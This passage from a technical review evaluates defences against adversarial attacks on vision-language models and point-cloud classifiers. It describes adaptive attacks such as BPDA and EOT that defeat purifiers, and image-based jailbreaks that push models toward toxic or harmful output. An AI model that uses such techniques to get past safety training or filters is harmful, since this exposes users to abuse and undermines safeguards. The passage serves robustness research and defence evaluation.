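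A small example shows how much the identity approximation can weaken an attack. Suppose an image has only two adjustable properties, broad shading and fine texture. The purifier passes on 90% of any change in shading but only 1% of any change in texture, and the model is ten times as sensitive to texture as to shading. An attacker who treats the purifier as the identity puts nearly all the effort into texture, which the purifier almost entirely removes, so a change of length 1 raises the loss by 0.19. An attacker with the true gradient would concentrate on shading and raise the loss by 0.91 with a change of the same length.

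Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with randomness. A purifier that draws fresh noise r on every run gives a different gradient each time, so the attacker averages K runs:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r\big[L(D_r(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_x L(D_{r_k}(x))$$

Averaging K runs divides the random error only by the square root of K. If the true slope for one pixel is 1 and single runs scatter around it with a standard deviation of 5, one run gives the right direction 58% of the time. The average of three runs does so 64% of the time, and the average of twenty 81%. Taking many attack steps also helps, because errors in successive steps partly cancel.

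### The record of diffusion purification on classifiers

DiffPure's scores fell when researchers applied these tools carefully. Nie and colleagues originally reported an accuracy of about 71% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, measured about 47%, and Dou and colleagues later measured 42.20%.

*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2025) attributes the inflated early scores to faulty code that produced inaccurate gradients and to tests that purified each attacked image only once. An attacker can often submit the same image again. If the purifier fails on one run in ten, ten submissions give the attacker a 65% chance of at least one success. The paper also argues that the attack changes the diffusion model's output, so that the "cleaned" image is itself adversarial. Purifying several copies and taking a majority vote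 helped, but smooth, large-scale perturbations still defeated this defence.

### DiffCAP's adaptive test

Fu and colleagues ran the most detailed adaptive test of a purifier in front of a text-generating model. They tested DiffCAP, which adds noise to an image until its CLIP features settle and then denoises it. They raised the perturbation budget to 8/255 and ran 50 steps of APGD on 100 images per dataset. The attack ran DiffCAP in full on every forward pass and treated it as the identity function when computing gradients. The version with EOT averaged three runs per step.

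The table gives CIDEr scores for COCO and Flickr30k and accuracy for the two question sets. The last three columns give results for attacked images after cleaning with DiffCAP.

| Model and task | Clean, no defence | Clean, DiffCAP | Unaware attack | BPDA | BPDA with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, COCO | 125.9 | 122.2 | 123.4 | 115.9 | 114.9 |
| LLaVA, Flickr30k | 81.7 | 78.0 | 76.2 | 73.4 | 74.6 |
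| LLaVA, TextVQA | 36.9% | 25.1% | 22.7% | 24.3% | 21.7% |
| LLaVA, VQAv2 | 74.3% | 69.9% | 67.5% | 65.4% | 66.9% |
| OpenFlamingo, COCO | 90.1 | 92.4 | 91.1 | 79.9 | 83.4 |
| OpenFlamingo, Flickr30k | 63.9 | 62.7 | 60.5 | 50.6 | 56.5 |
| OpenFlamingo, TextVQA | 23.1% | 18.6% | 17.6% | 18.2% | 16.0% |
| OpenFlamingo, VQAv2 | 46.2% | 47.1% | 44.6% | 44.5% | 39.5% |

On COCO, LLaVA's score falls by only 6%, from 122.2 to 114.9. OpenFlamingo loses more, up to 19% on Flickr30k. LLaVA's accuracy on TextVQA is 15.2 points below the undefended model's accuracy on clean images, but the cleaning accounts for 11.8 of those points.

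Fu and colleagues credit DiffCAP's variable stopping point, because the amount of noise then varies from image to image and is harder to approximate. That may be part of the explanation, but several of their results suggest that the attack was too weak to tell.

In four of the eight rows, the score is higher with EOT than without it, even though EOT averages over the purifier's randomness, which should help the attacker. With only 100 images, some of this is chance. Three runs per step may also be too few to improve the gradient much.

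Fu and colleagues also list very different scores for the models without DiffCAP, apparently from showing them the same attacked images. For example, LLaVA's COCO score under BPDA is 21.9 without the purifier and 115.9 with it. The attack's changes evidently fool LLaVA but don't survive the purifier, as one would expect if the identity were a poor substitute for DiffCAP's true gradient.

The underlying attack, plain APGD, was mild even against the undefended LLaVA. At 8/255 it left the model with 11.3 on COCO and 23.4% on VQAv2, whereas the ensemble attack at half that budget left it with 3.1 and 0%.

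DiffPure is a useful control because its record on classifiers is known. Under the BPDA attack at 8/255, DiffCAP scored 11.7 points higher than DiffPure on COCO. If DiffCAP's score was the 115.9 in the table, DiffPure scored about 104, close to the 106.5 it reached on clean images in the larger test. On CIFAR-10, however, a strong adaptive attack cuts DiffPure's accuracy by more than half. The two results could both be right, because CIFAR-10 images are tiny and the task is to label them, not caption them. But if the BPDA attack barely affects DiffPure, withstanding it is weak evidence that DiffCAP is secure.

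Adversarially trained encoders provide another check on DiffCAP's result. LLaVA with AdvXLCLIP-L and adversarial instruction tuning scored 84.1 on COCO at 8/255 in the single APGD test by Malik and colleagues. DiffCAP's 114.9 would put purification about 30 points ahead of one of the strongest trained defences. On classifiers, by contrast, the best adversarially trained model scores well above the purification defence DiffPure. Purification might suit captioning better, but a weak attack on DiffCAP is the simpler explanation for its lead.

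A stronger test looks feasible. DiffCAP denoises in steps of 0.015 on the diffusion time scale, and the published test set the minimum noise time at 0.04, so the denoising may take only about three steps. A laboratory that can already attack a model of seven billion parameters should be able to compute exact gradients through a few runs of the diffusion model. The stronger test should also use many more attack steps and noise samples, and attack the stopping rule. In the published test, the stopping rule affects only the forward pass, so the attacker never deliberately tries to make DiffCAP stop early. Finally, the tester could keep raising the limit on changes to the picture until the defence fails. If the defence still holds when the attacker can change the picture almost at will, the attack is faulty.

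The adaptive test covers only untargeted attacks. Making the model output an exact sentence despite a random purifier should be harder. But even if this worked in only 36% of runs, an attacker who posted the image where five people opened it would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

An attacker's knowledge of the defence also affects how much noise a defender should add. With its noise time shortened to 0.020, DiffPure trailed DiffCAP by 5.9 points against attackers unaware of the defence at 4/255, and by 18.2 points under BPDA at 8/255. In the BPDA test, the short setting also did worse than DiffPure's usual 0.075. The budget and the attack both changed between the two tests, so it isn't clear which mattered more. DiffCAP's minimum noise time at 8/255 is 0.04, twice the short setting, which may account for part of its lead.

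### Random noise against an informed attacker

A defence that adds noise without removing it is simpler and easier to attack. It computes D(x) = x + n, whose gradient with respect to x is exactly the identity, so an attacker needs only expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages gradients over random draws of the noise.

Malik and colleagues tested noise as a defence against an attack that used EOT with a noise range covering the defender's, and it still protected LLaVA well. They add that this protection does not extend to a fully informed white-box attacker, and they recommend noise only as a practical defence against attackers without full information.

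The difference between a noise-aware and a fully informed attacker may be whether the attacker knows the exact noise pattern that the system will add. An attacker who knows it can treat the noisy picture as a fixed picture and proceed as if there were no defence. Drawing fresh noise for each query prevents this, but it doesn't stop an attacker who averages over more samples and takes more steps. No certificate covers changes of this size. Some of the evidence may also come from an easier test, because the caption of a supplementary figure describes the attacker as unaware of the noise.

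The intermediate result has some practical value because operators can keep fresh noise secret. The method is much harder to keep secret than the noise, so a defence that fails once people know it exists offers little long-term protection.

### Changing the prompt

Bhagwatkar and colleagues reported in 2024 that rewording the prompt can make ordinary models more robust, but they used a single APGD attack. Malik and colleagues found that warnings and random text in the prompt barely protect a model with ordinary CLIP from the ensemble attack.

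With robust encoders, the same additions brought small further gains. These encoders' features still contain much of the correct content, and rewording the prompt may disrupt the part of the attack that depended on the original wording. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew the new wording could optimise for it, so even these gains might disappear.

### When attacked images score higher than clean ones

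A recent defence for CLIP as a classifier shows how an uninformed attacker can even help the defender. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer*, apply many transformations to each image, including crops, flips, blurring, compression and noise. They found that the features of a clean image scatter in all directions under these changes, while those of an attacked image tend to move together. Their method, directional bias-guided defence (DBD), follows that common movement further:

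$$\hat{f} = f_0 + \lambda\,\bar{d}, \qquad \bar{d} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(f_i - f_0)$$

Here f₀ is the original feature vector, f₁ to f_k are the vectors of the transformed images that CLIP classifies most confidently, and λ sets how far to move. If the movements point in similar enough directions, DBD treats the image as attacked and uses this formula. Otherwise it averages the transformed vectors.

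On average, CLIP with DBD classified attacked images more accurately than ordinary CLIP classified clean ones. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the attacker's use of the true label to decide which way to push the features. The direction of the push therefore contains information about that label, and reversing the push can correct even some mistakes that CLIP would have made on the clean image.

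The result depends on what the attacker knows. In the main test, the attacker has full access to CLIP but doesn't know about the defence, which Liu and colleagues consider realistic because CLIP's weights are public and operators can keep their defences private. The attack therefore pushes directly away from the true label, and accuracy above the clean level partly reflects how much information this reveals. An attacker who knew about DBD could instead look for a change that holds up under the transformations, or one whose reversal leads to another wrong label.

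Like CLIPure, DBD corrects a vector that LLaVA's decoder doesn't use. It also ranks the transformed images by the confidence of CLIP's labels, so it would need changes before it could protect a model that writes text.

### Comparing purifiers and robust encoders under the same attack

The tables in the paper that introduces DiffCAP compare defences that were tested against attackers with different information. The robust encoders, TeCoA and FARE, appear to do far worse than purification, but their scores match those reported by Schlarmann and colleagues to the last digit. Those scores come from white-box attacks on the defended models. The scores for DiffCAP and the other purifiers come from attacks made without knowledge of the defence.

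Schlarmann and colleagues also ran a test that allows a fairer comparison with the purifiers. They took the images they had computed against LLaVA and OpenFlamingo with ordinary CLIP and showed them to the same models with robust encoders. The robust encoders, like the purifiers, were therefore tested on attacks that did not account for the defence. The table gives COCO scores at 4/255. It has no white-box scores for the purifiers because their only adaptive test used a different budget and a weaker attack.

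| Defence | LLaVA, attack made on ordinary CLIP | LLaVA, white-box attack | OpenFlamingo, attack made on ordinary CLIP | OpenFlamingo, white-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 3.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| JPEG-DL | 77.2 | | 43.9 | |
| DiffPure | 105.0 | | 72.3 | |
| DiffCAP | 116.9 | | 78.4 | |
| TeCoA² | 105.7 | 30.3 | 79.0 | 21.2 |
| FARE² | 115.5 | 31.0 | 85.5 | 19.5 |
| TeCoA⁴ | 95.7 | 35.3 | 69.9 | 21.6 |
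| FARE⁴ | 105.3 | 40.9 | 79.9 | 22.8 |

Purification loses most of its advantage under the same kind of attack. FARE² is almost level with DiffCAP on LLaVA, seven points ahead of it on OpenFlamingo, and ahead of DiffPure on both models.

These comparisons are approximate because each attacked score comes from 500 random images, and the two groups may have drawn different ones. Schlarmann and colleagues report that FARE² scores 115.5 on attacked images and only 109.9 on clean ones, but they measured the clean score on the whole collection. An attack shouldn't improve captions, so their 500 images were probably easier than average. The 1.4-point gap between DiffCAP and FARE² is therefore too small to show which defence is better, and even the seven-point gap on OpenFlamingo needs to be measured again on a shared sample.

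If the two defences do protect captions about equally against an unaware attacker, speed and performance on clean images become more important in choosing between them. FARE² replaces the encoder's weights and adds no time per image, while DiffCAP adds about a second. On clean TextVQA images, LLaVA scores 31.9% with FARE² and 28.3% with DiffCAP, so FARE² also preserves slightly more of the text in the images. DiffCAP does better on captions for clean images, though sampling affects that comparison too.

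The white-box columns show that a score against an unaware attacker is a poor guide to the score against an informed one. With FARE², LLaVA's score drops from 115.5 to 31.0 when the attacker uses the defended model's own gradients. The best of the four encoders on LLaVA also changes, from FARE² when the attack comes from ordinary CLIP to FARE⁴ under white-box attack. A purifier that scores 116.9 against an unaware attacker could likewise score anywhere from very low to very high against an informed one.

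### Transfer attacks between encoders

An attacker often falls between these two cases. The attacker may suspect that a system uses a robust encoder but not know which one, and so compute the attack on a public robust encoder instead of ordinary CLIP. Malik and colleagues tested this with four versions of LLaVA, each fully retrained with a different encoder. They used the ensemble attack to compute images against each version, then tested them on all four. The table gives COCO scores at 8/255, with white-box attacks on the diagonal.

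| Attack made on | Shown to CLIP | Shown to FARE⁴ | Shown to AdvXL-H | Shown to AdvXL-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 2.0 | 114.1 | 108.4 | 109.8 |
| FARE⁴ | 44.9 | 19.1 | 105.3 | 104.6 |
| AdvXL-H | 111.8 | 96.6 | 44.1 | 95.1 |
| AdvXL-G | 113.8 | 100.2 | 93.1 | 46.6 |

Attacks made on ordinary CLIP barely affect any of the robust encoders. The AdvXL versions of LLaVA lose less than a point from their scores of 108.4 and 110.4 on clean photographs. FARE⁴ loses a little more from its clean score of about 117, but almost nothing at 4/255.

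Attacks transfer better to a robust encoder when they are made on another robust encoder than when they are made on ordinary CLIP. FARE⁴ scores 114.1 on images made with ordinary CLIP and 96.6 on images made with AdvXL-H, even though FARE⁴ started from CLIP's weights and AdvXL-H did not. A plausible reason is that an attack on ordinary CLIP exploits weaknesses that adversarial training removes, while an attack on a robust encoder has to change features that several robust encoders share. Testing a robust encoder only with images made on ordinary CLIP therefore overstates its protection, even against an attacker who never learns which encoder the system uses.

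The language model affects whether an attack transfers much less than the image encoder does. Images that Schlarmann and colleagues computed against OpenFlamingo at 4/255 cut the score of LLaVA with ordinary CLIP to 25.5, and images computed against LLaVA cut OpenFlamingo's to 8.3. The two systems have different decoders and connect them to the encoder differently, but both use CLIP. Malik and colleagues tested four models that share one language model, and attacks still transferred poorly between unrelated encoders.

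Defenders benefit from an encoder that is both robust and unusual. An image altered to fool a popular encoder can work against many products that use it.

### Commercial systems

Attackers outside a company can't compute gradients through its closed models, so they rely mostly on transfer attacks from public ones. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023) used public encoders and multimodal models to make adversarial images, then submitted them to several chatbots (*How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*). Bard described the picture wrongly in 22% of cases, Bing Chat in 26% and Baidu's ERNIE Bot in 86%. Schlarmann and colleagues note that the perturbations in the Bard test were large.

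Two years later, success rates were much higher. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, reported targeted success rates above 90% on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1, which were then among OpenAI's strongest models. Targeted attacks are normally harder than making a model describe a picture wrongly, so the percentages understate the change since 2023. But both the attacks and the target models had changed, and OpenAI has since released newer models.

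These results don't directly test the defences developed for classifiers, because a user can't see whether a closed system runs a robust encoder, compresses uploads or purifies them. An attack may fail because of one of these defences, but also because the system's encoder is unlike any public one or because the image was resized. If an attack succeeds, any protection the company uses was not enough to stop it, but we don't learn how a known defence would have performed.

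Researchers can test the same kind of attack on open models with a known defence in place. Malik and colleagues computed transferable adversarial images on five public encoders at once, including three sizes of CLIP, with a budget of 16/255. They then asked versions of LLaVA to describe 100 of these images in detail, and GPT-4 judged whether each description named the main object correctly. Models with the AdvXLCLIP encoders were 10 to 12% more accurate than the closest robust alternative, a difference of about a dozen images at most. None of the five encoders used for the attack was adversarially trained, and the transfer results at 8/255 suggest that an attacker who added a robust encoder might reduce the advantage.

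## Tests where the attacker wants harmful text

The attacks described so far mostly make a model misdescribe a picture or repeat a chosen sentence. An attacker can also use a picture to jailbreak a model, which means making it comply with a request it would normally refuse, such as a request for disinformation or for help with a crime. Researchers have tested the same robust encoders and purifiers against jailbreaking, but the results must be interpreted differently.

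### An aim with no counterpart in classification

The right response to a harmful request is a refusal, whatever the picture shows, whereas a classifier can't refuse and its correct label depends only on the picture. Refusals come from the language decoder's safety training, and image defences don't add to that training. They try to make an attacked picture affect the model in the same way as the clean one, so even a perfect image defence wouldn't make the model refuse a request that it would comply with when shown the clean picture.

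The attacker can also change the picture more than in most of the earlier tests, where the change had to be small because an honest user might notice it. Here the attacker is usually the user, so the picture can look as strange as the attacker likes. Budgets in these tests run from 16/255 to 128/255, and the largest lets each colour value move by about half of its full range. Some attacks have no limit. The attacker also wants one picture that works with many requests.

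*Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Henderson and colleagues, 2023) introduced the attack that most later tests reuse. It is an output attack that raises the probability of a small collection of abusive sentences instead of a single target. The resulting picture made models repeat such abuse and also made them more likely to write disinformation and encourage violence, which the collection didn't cover.

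Qi and colleagues compare this to prompt tuning, which adapts a language model by optimising its input without changing its weights. Images are easier to optimise than text because an attacker can adjust pixels almost continuously but can only choose among separate words. When they optimised text for the same goal, the search took about 12 times as much computation and had less effect, although they caution that better search methods could narrow the gap.

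The main target was MiniGPT-4, which uses Vicuna as its decoder. Its safety training was weak even before the attack, since with an ordinary picture it complied with 48.9% of requests for disinformation and 50.1% of requests about violence or crime. An attack limited to 16/255 raised these rates to 58.9% and 80.0%, and an attack with no limit raised them to 91.1% and 84.0%.

### Harmful answers to 40 requests

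Schlarmann and colleagues ran this attack on LLaVA with the original CLIP encoder and with their robust encoders, TeCoA⁴ and FARE⁴. They computed the attacked pictures separately for each encoder, so the attacker had full access to the defended model. Fu and colleagues ran the attack on MiniGPT-4 and then cleaned the picture with their purifier, DiffCAP. Both groups used 40 harmful requests, and the table shows how many got a harmful answer.

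| Model and defence | Clean picture | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, original CLIP | 12 | 24 | 28 | 36 |
| LLaVA, TeCoA⁴ | 14 | 14 | 14 | 23 |
| LLaVA, FARE⁴ | 13 | 15 | 16 | 23 |
| MiniGPT-4, no defence | 16 | 24 | | |
| MiniGPT-4, DiffCAP | | 14 | | |

The attack adds 12 harmful answers to the clean count at 16/255 and 24 at 64/255 with the original CLIP, compared with 2 and 10 with FARE⁴. But FARE⁴ doesn't lower the clean count itself, which is 13, compared with 12 for the original encoder. DiffCAP removes the attack's entire effect on MiniGPT-4, but the model still answers more than a third of the requests harmfully.

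An image defence can thus remove the effect of the altered picture, but it leaves the model's own tendency to comply with harmful requests. DiffCAP cut harmful answers from 24 to 14, which returned the model to roughly its usual poor behaviour, so the drop does not show that the defence made the model safer than it was without the attack.

FARE⁴ blocked most of the attack's effect even at 32/255, eight times the perturbation limit used in its training. This is a better result than Qi and colleagues' argument suggests. They had expected adversarial training to be of little use here because it takes a lot of compute, mostly relies on a fixed set of classes and assumes small changes. FARE trains only the encoder and uses no classes.

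At 64/255 the protection weakened, mainly for the 11 requests for abuse of particular groups, which are the closest to the sentences that the attack optimises for. Harmful answers to these requests rose from 3 at 32/255 to 9 at 64/255 with FARE⁴, and from 2 to 10 with TeCoA⁴. On the 13 requests about crime, the model gave only 2 harmful answers at 64/255 with FARE⁴ and 1 with TeCoA⁴, compared with 9 with the original CLIP.

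All these counts come from small samples. If the 40 requests were a random sample, 14 harmful answers would be compatible with a true rate between about 22% and 50%. MiniGPT-4 gave 14 harmful answers with DiffCAP and 16 with a clean picture, which is no evidence that cleaning makes it safer than a clean picture does. The gap between 36 and 23 at 64/255 is too wide for the choice of requests to explain. However, each count for LLaVA seems to depend on a single attacked picture, and another picture might give a different gap.

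### Toxic language on a larger set of prompts

Larger tests use RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings that tend to lead to toxic continuations. These tests commonly use about 1,200 of the hardest openings, and an automatic classifier scores each output for insults, threats, obscenity and similar features. Because the scores measure offensive language rather than compliance with harmful requests, the classifier could miss polite, accurate instructions for a crime and flag a rude joke as toxic.

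In their June 2026 study, Malik and colleagues ran the attack on versions of LLaVA, giving it full access to each defended model. None of the models had been trained against jailbreaks. The table shows the number of toxic outputs.

| Encoder in LLaVA | 16/255 | 64/255 | 128/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 573 | 503 | 541 |
| FARE⁴ | 274 | 299 | 626 |
| Sim-CLIP⁴ | 238 | 422 | 454 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 217 | 272 | 271 |
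| AdvXLCLIP-L with adversarial instruction tuning | 196 | 252 | 261 |

AdvXLCLIP-L, which was trained on attacked web images, cuts the number of toxic outputs by about half or more at every budget. FARE⁴ does nearly as well at the two smaller budgets but is worse than the undefended encoder at 128/255. Adversarial instruction tuning, which attacks the images while LLaVA learns to answer, lowers the count by only another 10 to 21 outputs. Each of these differences could be due to chance, although the count falls at all three budgets. The tuning teaches the model to give its usual answers despite an attack, so there is little reason to expect it to refuse more often.

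The table has no results for clean pictures, so it doesn't show how many of the remaining toxic outputs are due to the attack. With AdvXLCLIP-L at 16/255, about 18% of outputs are toxic. The model might produce nearly as many with clean pictures, which would mean the encoder has removed nearly all of the attack's effect, or it might produce far fewer.

The attack is also erratic. With the original CLIP, it produced fewer toxic outputs at a budget of 64/255 than at 16/255. The attack makes one set of abusive sentences more likely, and how well this transfers to other prompts may vary between pictures. A difference of about 50 between two entries in the table may therefore mean little.

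*Robust-LLaVA* (Malik et al., 2025) reports 272 toxic outputs for LLaVA with AdvXL-H at 128/255. The June 2026 study reports the same total for AdvXLCLIP-L at 64/255, and the counts for individual kinds of toxicity also match. Two different encoders attacked at different budgets are unlikely to produce identical results, so the encoder or the budget is probably mislabelled in one of the tables. The overall advantage over the original CLIP doesn't depend on this entry, because it also appears at the other budgets.

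The 2025 study reports 137 toxic outputs for AdvXL-G at 128/255, about half as many as the later study reports for AdvXLCLIP-L, but AdvXL-G produces worse captions under attack. An encoder that passes less detail to the decoder may also give an attacker less to exploit, so the best encoder for captions may not be the best at preventing harmful output. HADES, a different attack that hides harmful intent in the picture, also had its lowest success rates against the AdvXL models, which improved most on financial and privacy-related requests.

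### How much purification removes

Qi and colleagues tested DiffPure on MiniGPT-4 with 1,225 of the toxicity prompts. In their baseline, which used an ordinary picture, 34.8% of outputs were toxic. The table shows the rates for attacked pictures before and after purification at three noise levels. The noise level is √(1 − α), the weight of the noise when DiffPure mixes it with the image. DiffPure's usual setting corresponds to a noise level of about 0.25.

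| Attack budget | Not purified | Noise 0.25 | Noise 0.5 | Noise 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 53.6% | 49.8% | 37.5% | 48.1% |
| 32/255 | 59.4% | 48.8% | 32.7% | 36.1% |
| 64/255 | 67.2% | 29.9% | 37.1% | 39.3% |
| No limit | 66.0% | 33.8% | 32.8% | 31.0% |

They conclude that all three noise levels purify the pictures effectively and bring toxicity back to the baseline. This holds for most of the table, but not for the attack at 16/255. That attack raised toxicity 18.8 points above the baseline, and purification removed only 3.8 of those points at the lowest noise level and 5.5 at the highest.

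Small perturbations are unlikely to be harder to clean than large ones in general. Each row appears to use one attacked picture, so the pattern may reflect quirks of those pictures. Purification may also affect toxicity by changing what the picture shows, and the test has no control in which a clean picture is put through the same purifier.

Even where purification worked best, about 30% of outputs were still toxic. Toxicity varied much more with the choice of decoder. Given an ordinary picture, a version of LLaVA built on LLaMA-2-Chat responded toxically to only 9.2% of prompts, while MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, both built on Vicuna, did so for about 34%. Vicuna had learned to refuse mainly from ChatGPT conversations, whereas LLaMA-2-Chat was extensively trained for safety with human feedback. The three models differ in other ways too, but the decoder's training most likely explains the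 gap.

Safety training didn't protect that model from the attack, which raised its rate to 52.3%. A system needs both a decoder that refuses and an image defence that stops a picture from undoing the refusal, but none of these studies tested the two together. All the models date from 2023 or use decoders from that year, so their clean rates are weak evidence of how often current systems comply.

### How hard the attackers tried

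The tests of robust encoders are stricter than those of purifiers because the attacker used the defended model's gradients. Even so, Schlarmann and colleagues call their test preliminary and warn that it "might overestimate robustness". Jailbreaking methods were developing quickly, and the researchers used an existing attack without trying to improve it. That attack also works indirectly, by making abusive text more likely in general. An attacker who wanted help with one particular request might do better by targeting that request.

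In the purifier tests, the attacker developed the attack on the undefended model without knowing about the purifier. Fu and colleagues tested DiffCAP against adaptive attacks only on captioning and question answering, and leave a fuller jailbreak test to future work. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that an adaptive attack might defeat DiffPure. An attacker can also resubmit the same image until one attempt gets past the purifier.

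### Harmful instructions that anyone can read

Some jailbreaks, such as FigStep, put the harmful instruction into the picture as legible text, so the typed prompt can look innocent. Defences against small perturbations don't apply, because there is no clean original to recover. A robust encoder should give the decoder an accurate representation of the picture, including the instruction. A purifier might blur small lettering by accident, as DiffPure does with shop signs, but an attacker can write in larger letters.

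Stopping this attack requires judging what the user is requesting with the picture and the prompt. *VLMSHIELD* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that does this before the model receives the input. It combines CLIP's summary vectors for the picture and the text, and a small neural network trained on harmless and malicious examples uses the result to determine whether to block the request. On kinds of data absent from its training, attacks succeeded less than 2.13% of the time, and adaptive attacks succeeded at most 1.41% of the time. The detector let through between 96.33% and 100% of harmless requests, depending on the dataset, so at worst it wrongly blocked about one in 27.

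## Tests of point-cloud defences on 3D language models

*On the Adversarial Robustness of 3D Large Vision-Language Models* (Liu and Cheung, 2026) tested three defences developed for point-cloud classifiers on PointLLM and similar models, which describe 3D objects in text. None of the three helped much. They might have failed because these models generate text, but the attack may also defeat the same defences on an ordinary classifier.

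### How attackers change a point cloud

The points in a cloud have no fixed order, and some clouds record a colour for each point. Classifiers often take 1,024 points per object, while PointLLM and a similar model, GPT4Point, take 8,192. An attacker can add or delete points, but most attacks use the gradient to decide which way to move existing ones, as image attacks use it to decide how to change pixels.

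Hiding the change is harder than in a photograph, because a bare surface has no texture to conceal it and a single stray point is easy to see. Some attacks limit how far each point may move. Others add a penalty for distortion to the attack loss and minimise the sum,

$$L_{\text{adv}}(x+\delta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{dis}}(x,\, x+\delta)$$

where λ sets how heavily distortion counts.

Researchers measure the distortion in several ways. The Chamfer distance between the original cloud P and the attacked cloud P′ matches each point to the nearest point in the other cloud and averages the squared distances:

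$$\text{CD}(P,P') = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{a\in P} d(a,P')^2 + \frac{1}{|P'|}\sum_{b\in P'} d(b,P)^2$$

where d(a, P′) is the distance from point a to the nearest point in P′.

The Hausdorff distance is the largest of these nearest-point distances instead of an average. If an attacker moves one point in a cloud of 1,000 away from the surface by 0.3, the Chamfer distance is about 0.00009 and the Hausdorff distance is 0.3. If the attacker instead moves every point outwards by 0.01, the Chamfer distance is about 0.0002 and the Hausdorff distance is 0.01. The first change is much easier to see, although its Chamfer distance is smaller.

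A third measure uses curvature. If n_p is the direction at right angles to the surface at point p, the curvature there is the average, over the k nearest neighbours q, of

$$\left|\left\langle \frac{q-p}{\|q-p\|_2},\; n_p\right\rangle\right|$$

This is zero on a flat surface, where all the neighbours lie in one plane, and close to one at the tip of a spike. The curvature standard deviation (CSD) distance compares how much curvature varies around each point in the two clouds. It is sensitive to dents in surfaces that should be smooth.

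Lou, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Hide in Thicket*, designed an attack, HiT-ADV, to avoid stray points altogether. It bends small regions of the surface:

1. Score each point by how much it contributes to the correct label and how much the curvature varies around it, since people rarely notice changes to an intricate surface.
2. Choose high-scoring points from different parts of the object as centres.
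3. Give each centre i a displacement δ_i, and move every point p_j by a weighted average of these displacements, with nearby centres counting most.
4. Adjust the displacements and the width of each affected region to fool the classifier while keeping the distortion small.

The weighted average in step 3 is

$$p'_j = p_j + \frac{\sum_i w_{ij}\,\delta_i}{\sum_i w_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\|\tilde{p}_i - p_j\|_2^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\right)$$

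where $\tilde{p}_i$ is the position of centre i and σ_i is the width of its region. Neighbouring points get nearly the same displacement, so the surface stays smooth. Lou and colleagues 3D-printed objects from a version of the attack, scanned them again and still fooled the classifier.

### Removing points and filling the gaps

Simple random sampling (SRS), the simplest defence, deletes points at random and gives the rest to the classifier. It can work if the attack depends on a few carefully placed points.

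Statistical outlier removal (SOR) chooses which points to delete. It computes each point's average distance d_i to its k nearest neighbours, then the mean μ and standard deviation s of these averages over the whole cloud, and keeps only the points for which

$$d_i < \mu + \alpha s$$

DUP-Net applies this filter with k = 2 and α = 1.1, then passes the remaining points to PU-Net, a network trained to turn a sparse cloud into a denser one. The filter is meant to remove the attacker's points, and PU-Net is meant to restore a natural surface.

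Outlier removal depends on the spacing between points, which a smooth deformation hardly changes. Suppose the points' average distances to their neighbours have a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.01, and the threshold is 0.041. The filter deletes a lone point 0.1 from the surface because its average distance is over the threshold. If fifty neighbouring points move 0.1 together, those in the middle are still about 0.03 apart, so the filter keeps them.

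*Extending Adversarial Attacks and Defenses to Deep 3D Point Cloud Classifiers* (2019) tested simple defences and concluded that point-cloud classifiers were easier to defend than image classifiers. But Sun, Koenig and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks*, showed that much of DUP-Net's success depended on attackers not accounting for the defence. They tested it with PointNet, a widely used classifier, on ModelNet40, a collection of computer-designed objects in 40 categories.

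| Parts of the system the attacker accounts for | Accuracy with DUP-Net | Average size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 86.3% | 0 |
| PointNet only | 84.5% | 0.77 |
| PointNet and the upsampler | 74.7% | 0.71 |
| PointNet, the upsampler and the filter | 0% | 1.62 |

The filter's keep-or-delete decision has no useful gradient, so Sun and colleagues recorded which points the filter kept at each step and sent gradients through those points only, much as BPDA does for image purifiers. The successful attack needed changes about twice as large, but they found these almost impossible to see. DUP-Net also did badly against a PGD attack that could move each coordinate by at most 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1, with an accuracy of 5.4%.

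### Diffusion and wavelet purifiers

PointDP and Ada3Diff apply diffusion purification to point clouds, adding noise to the points' positions instead of to colours. Ada3Diff estimates how distorted the cloud is and uses the estimate to decide how much noise to add. This is similar to DiffCAP's approach for images and carries a similar risk, because an attack with a low distortion estimate will get too little noise.

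Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PWAVEP*, proposed a purifier that needs no training. They argue that an attacker who wants to stay hidden will mostly add fine, rapidly varying noise, because neighbouring shifts in opposite directions leave the overall shape intact. PWAVEP looks for that noise in the following way:

1. Link each point to its 20 nearest neighbours, and treat the coordinates as signals on the resulting network.
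2. Split the signals with a wavelet transform, which separates broad shape from fine detail and records where the detail is.
3. Score each point by how strongly its fine detail affects the classifier's loss and by how unusual its spacing is.
4. For the 9% of points ranked just below the top 1%, set the most influential fine-detail component to zero, then rebuild the cloud.
5. Delete the top 1%.

Step 3 uses the classifier's own prediction instead of the true label, so the defender doesn't need to know the label. PWAVEP lowered accuracy on clean objects by about one percentage point. In tests with four classifiers, five attacks and two datasets, it ranked first or second in accuracy in most cases. The attacks targeted the classifier without the purifier.

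HiT-ADV does not fit this theory well because it bends the surface smoothly. Li and colleagues also tested a plain filter that discards all fine detail. On DGCNN, a classifier that links neighbouring points into a graph, the filter gave 76% to 84% accuracy on ModelNet40 against the other four attacks but only 63.17% against HiT-ADV. The filter keeps the broad shape, which evidently still contains part of HiT-ADV's deformation.

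### Adversarial training on point clouds

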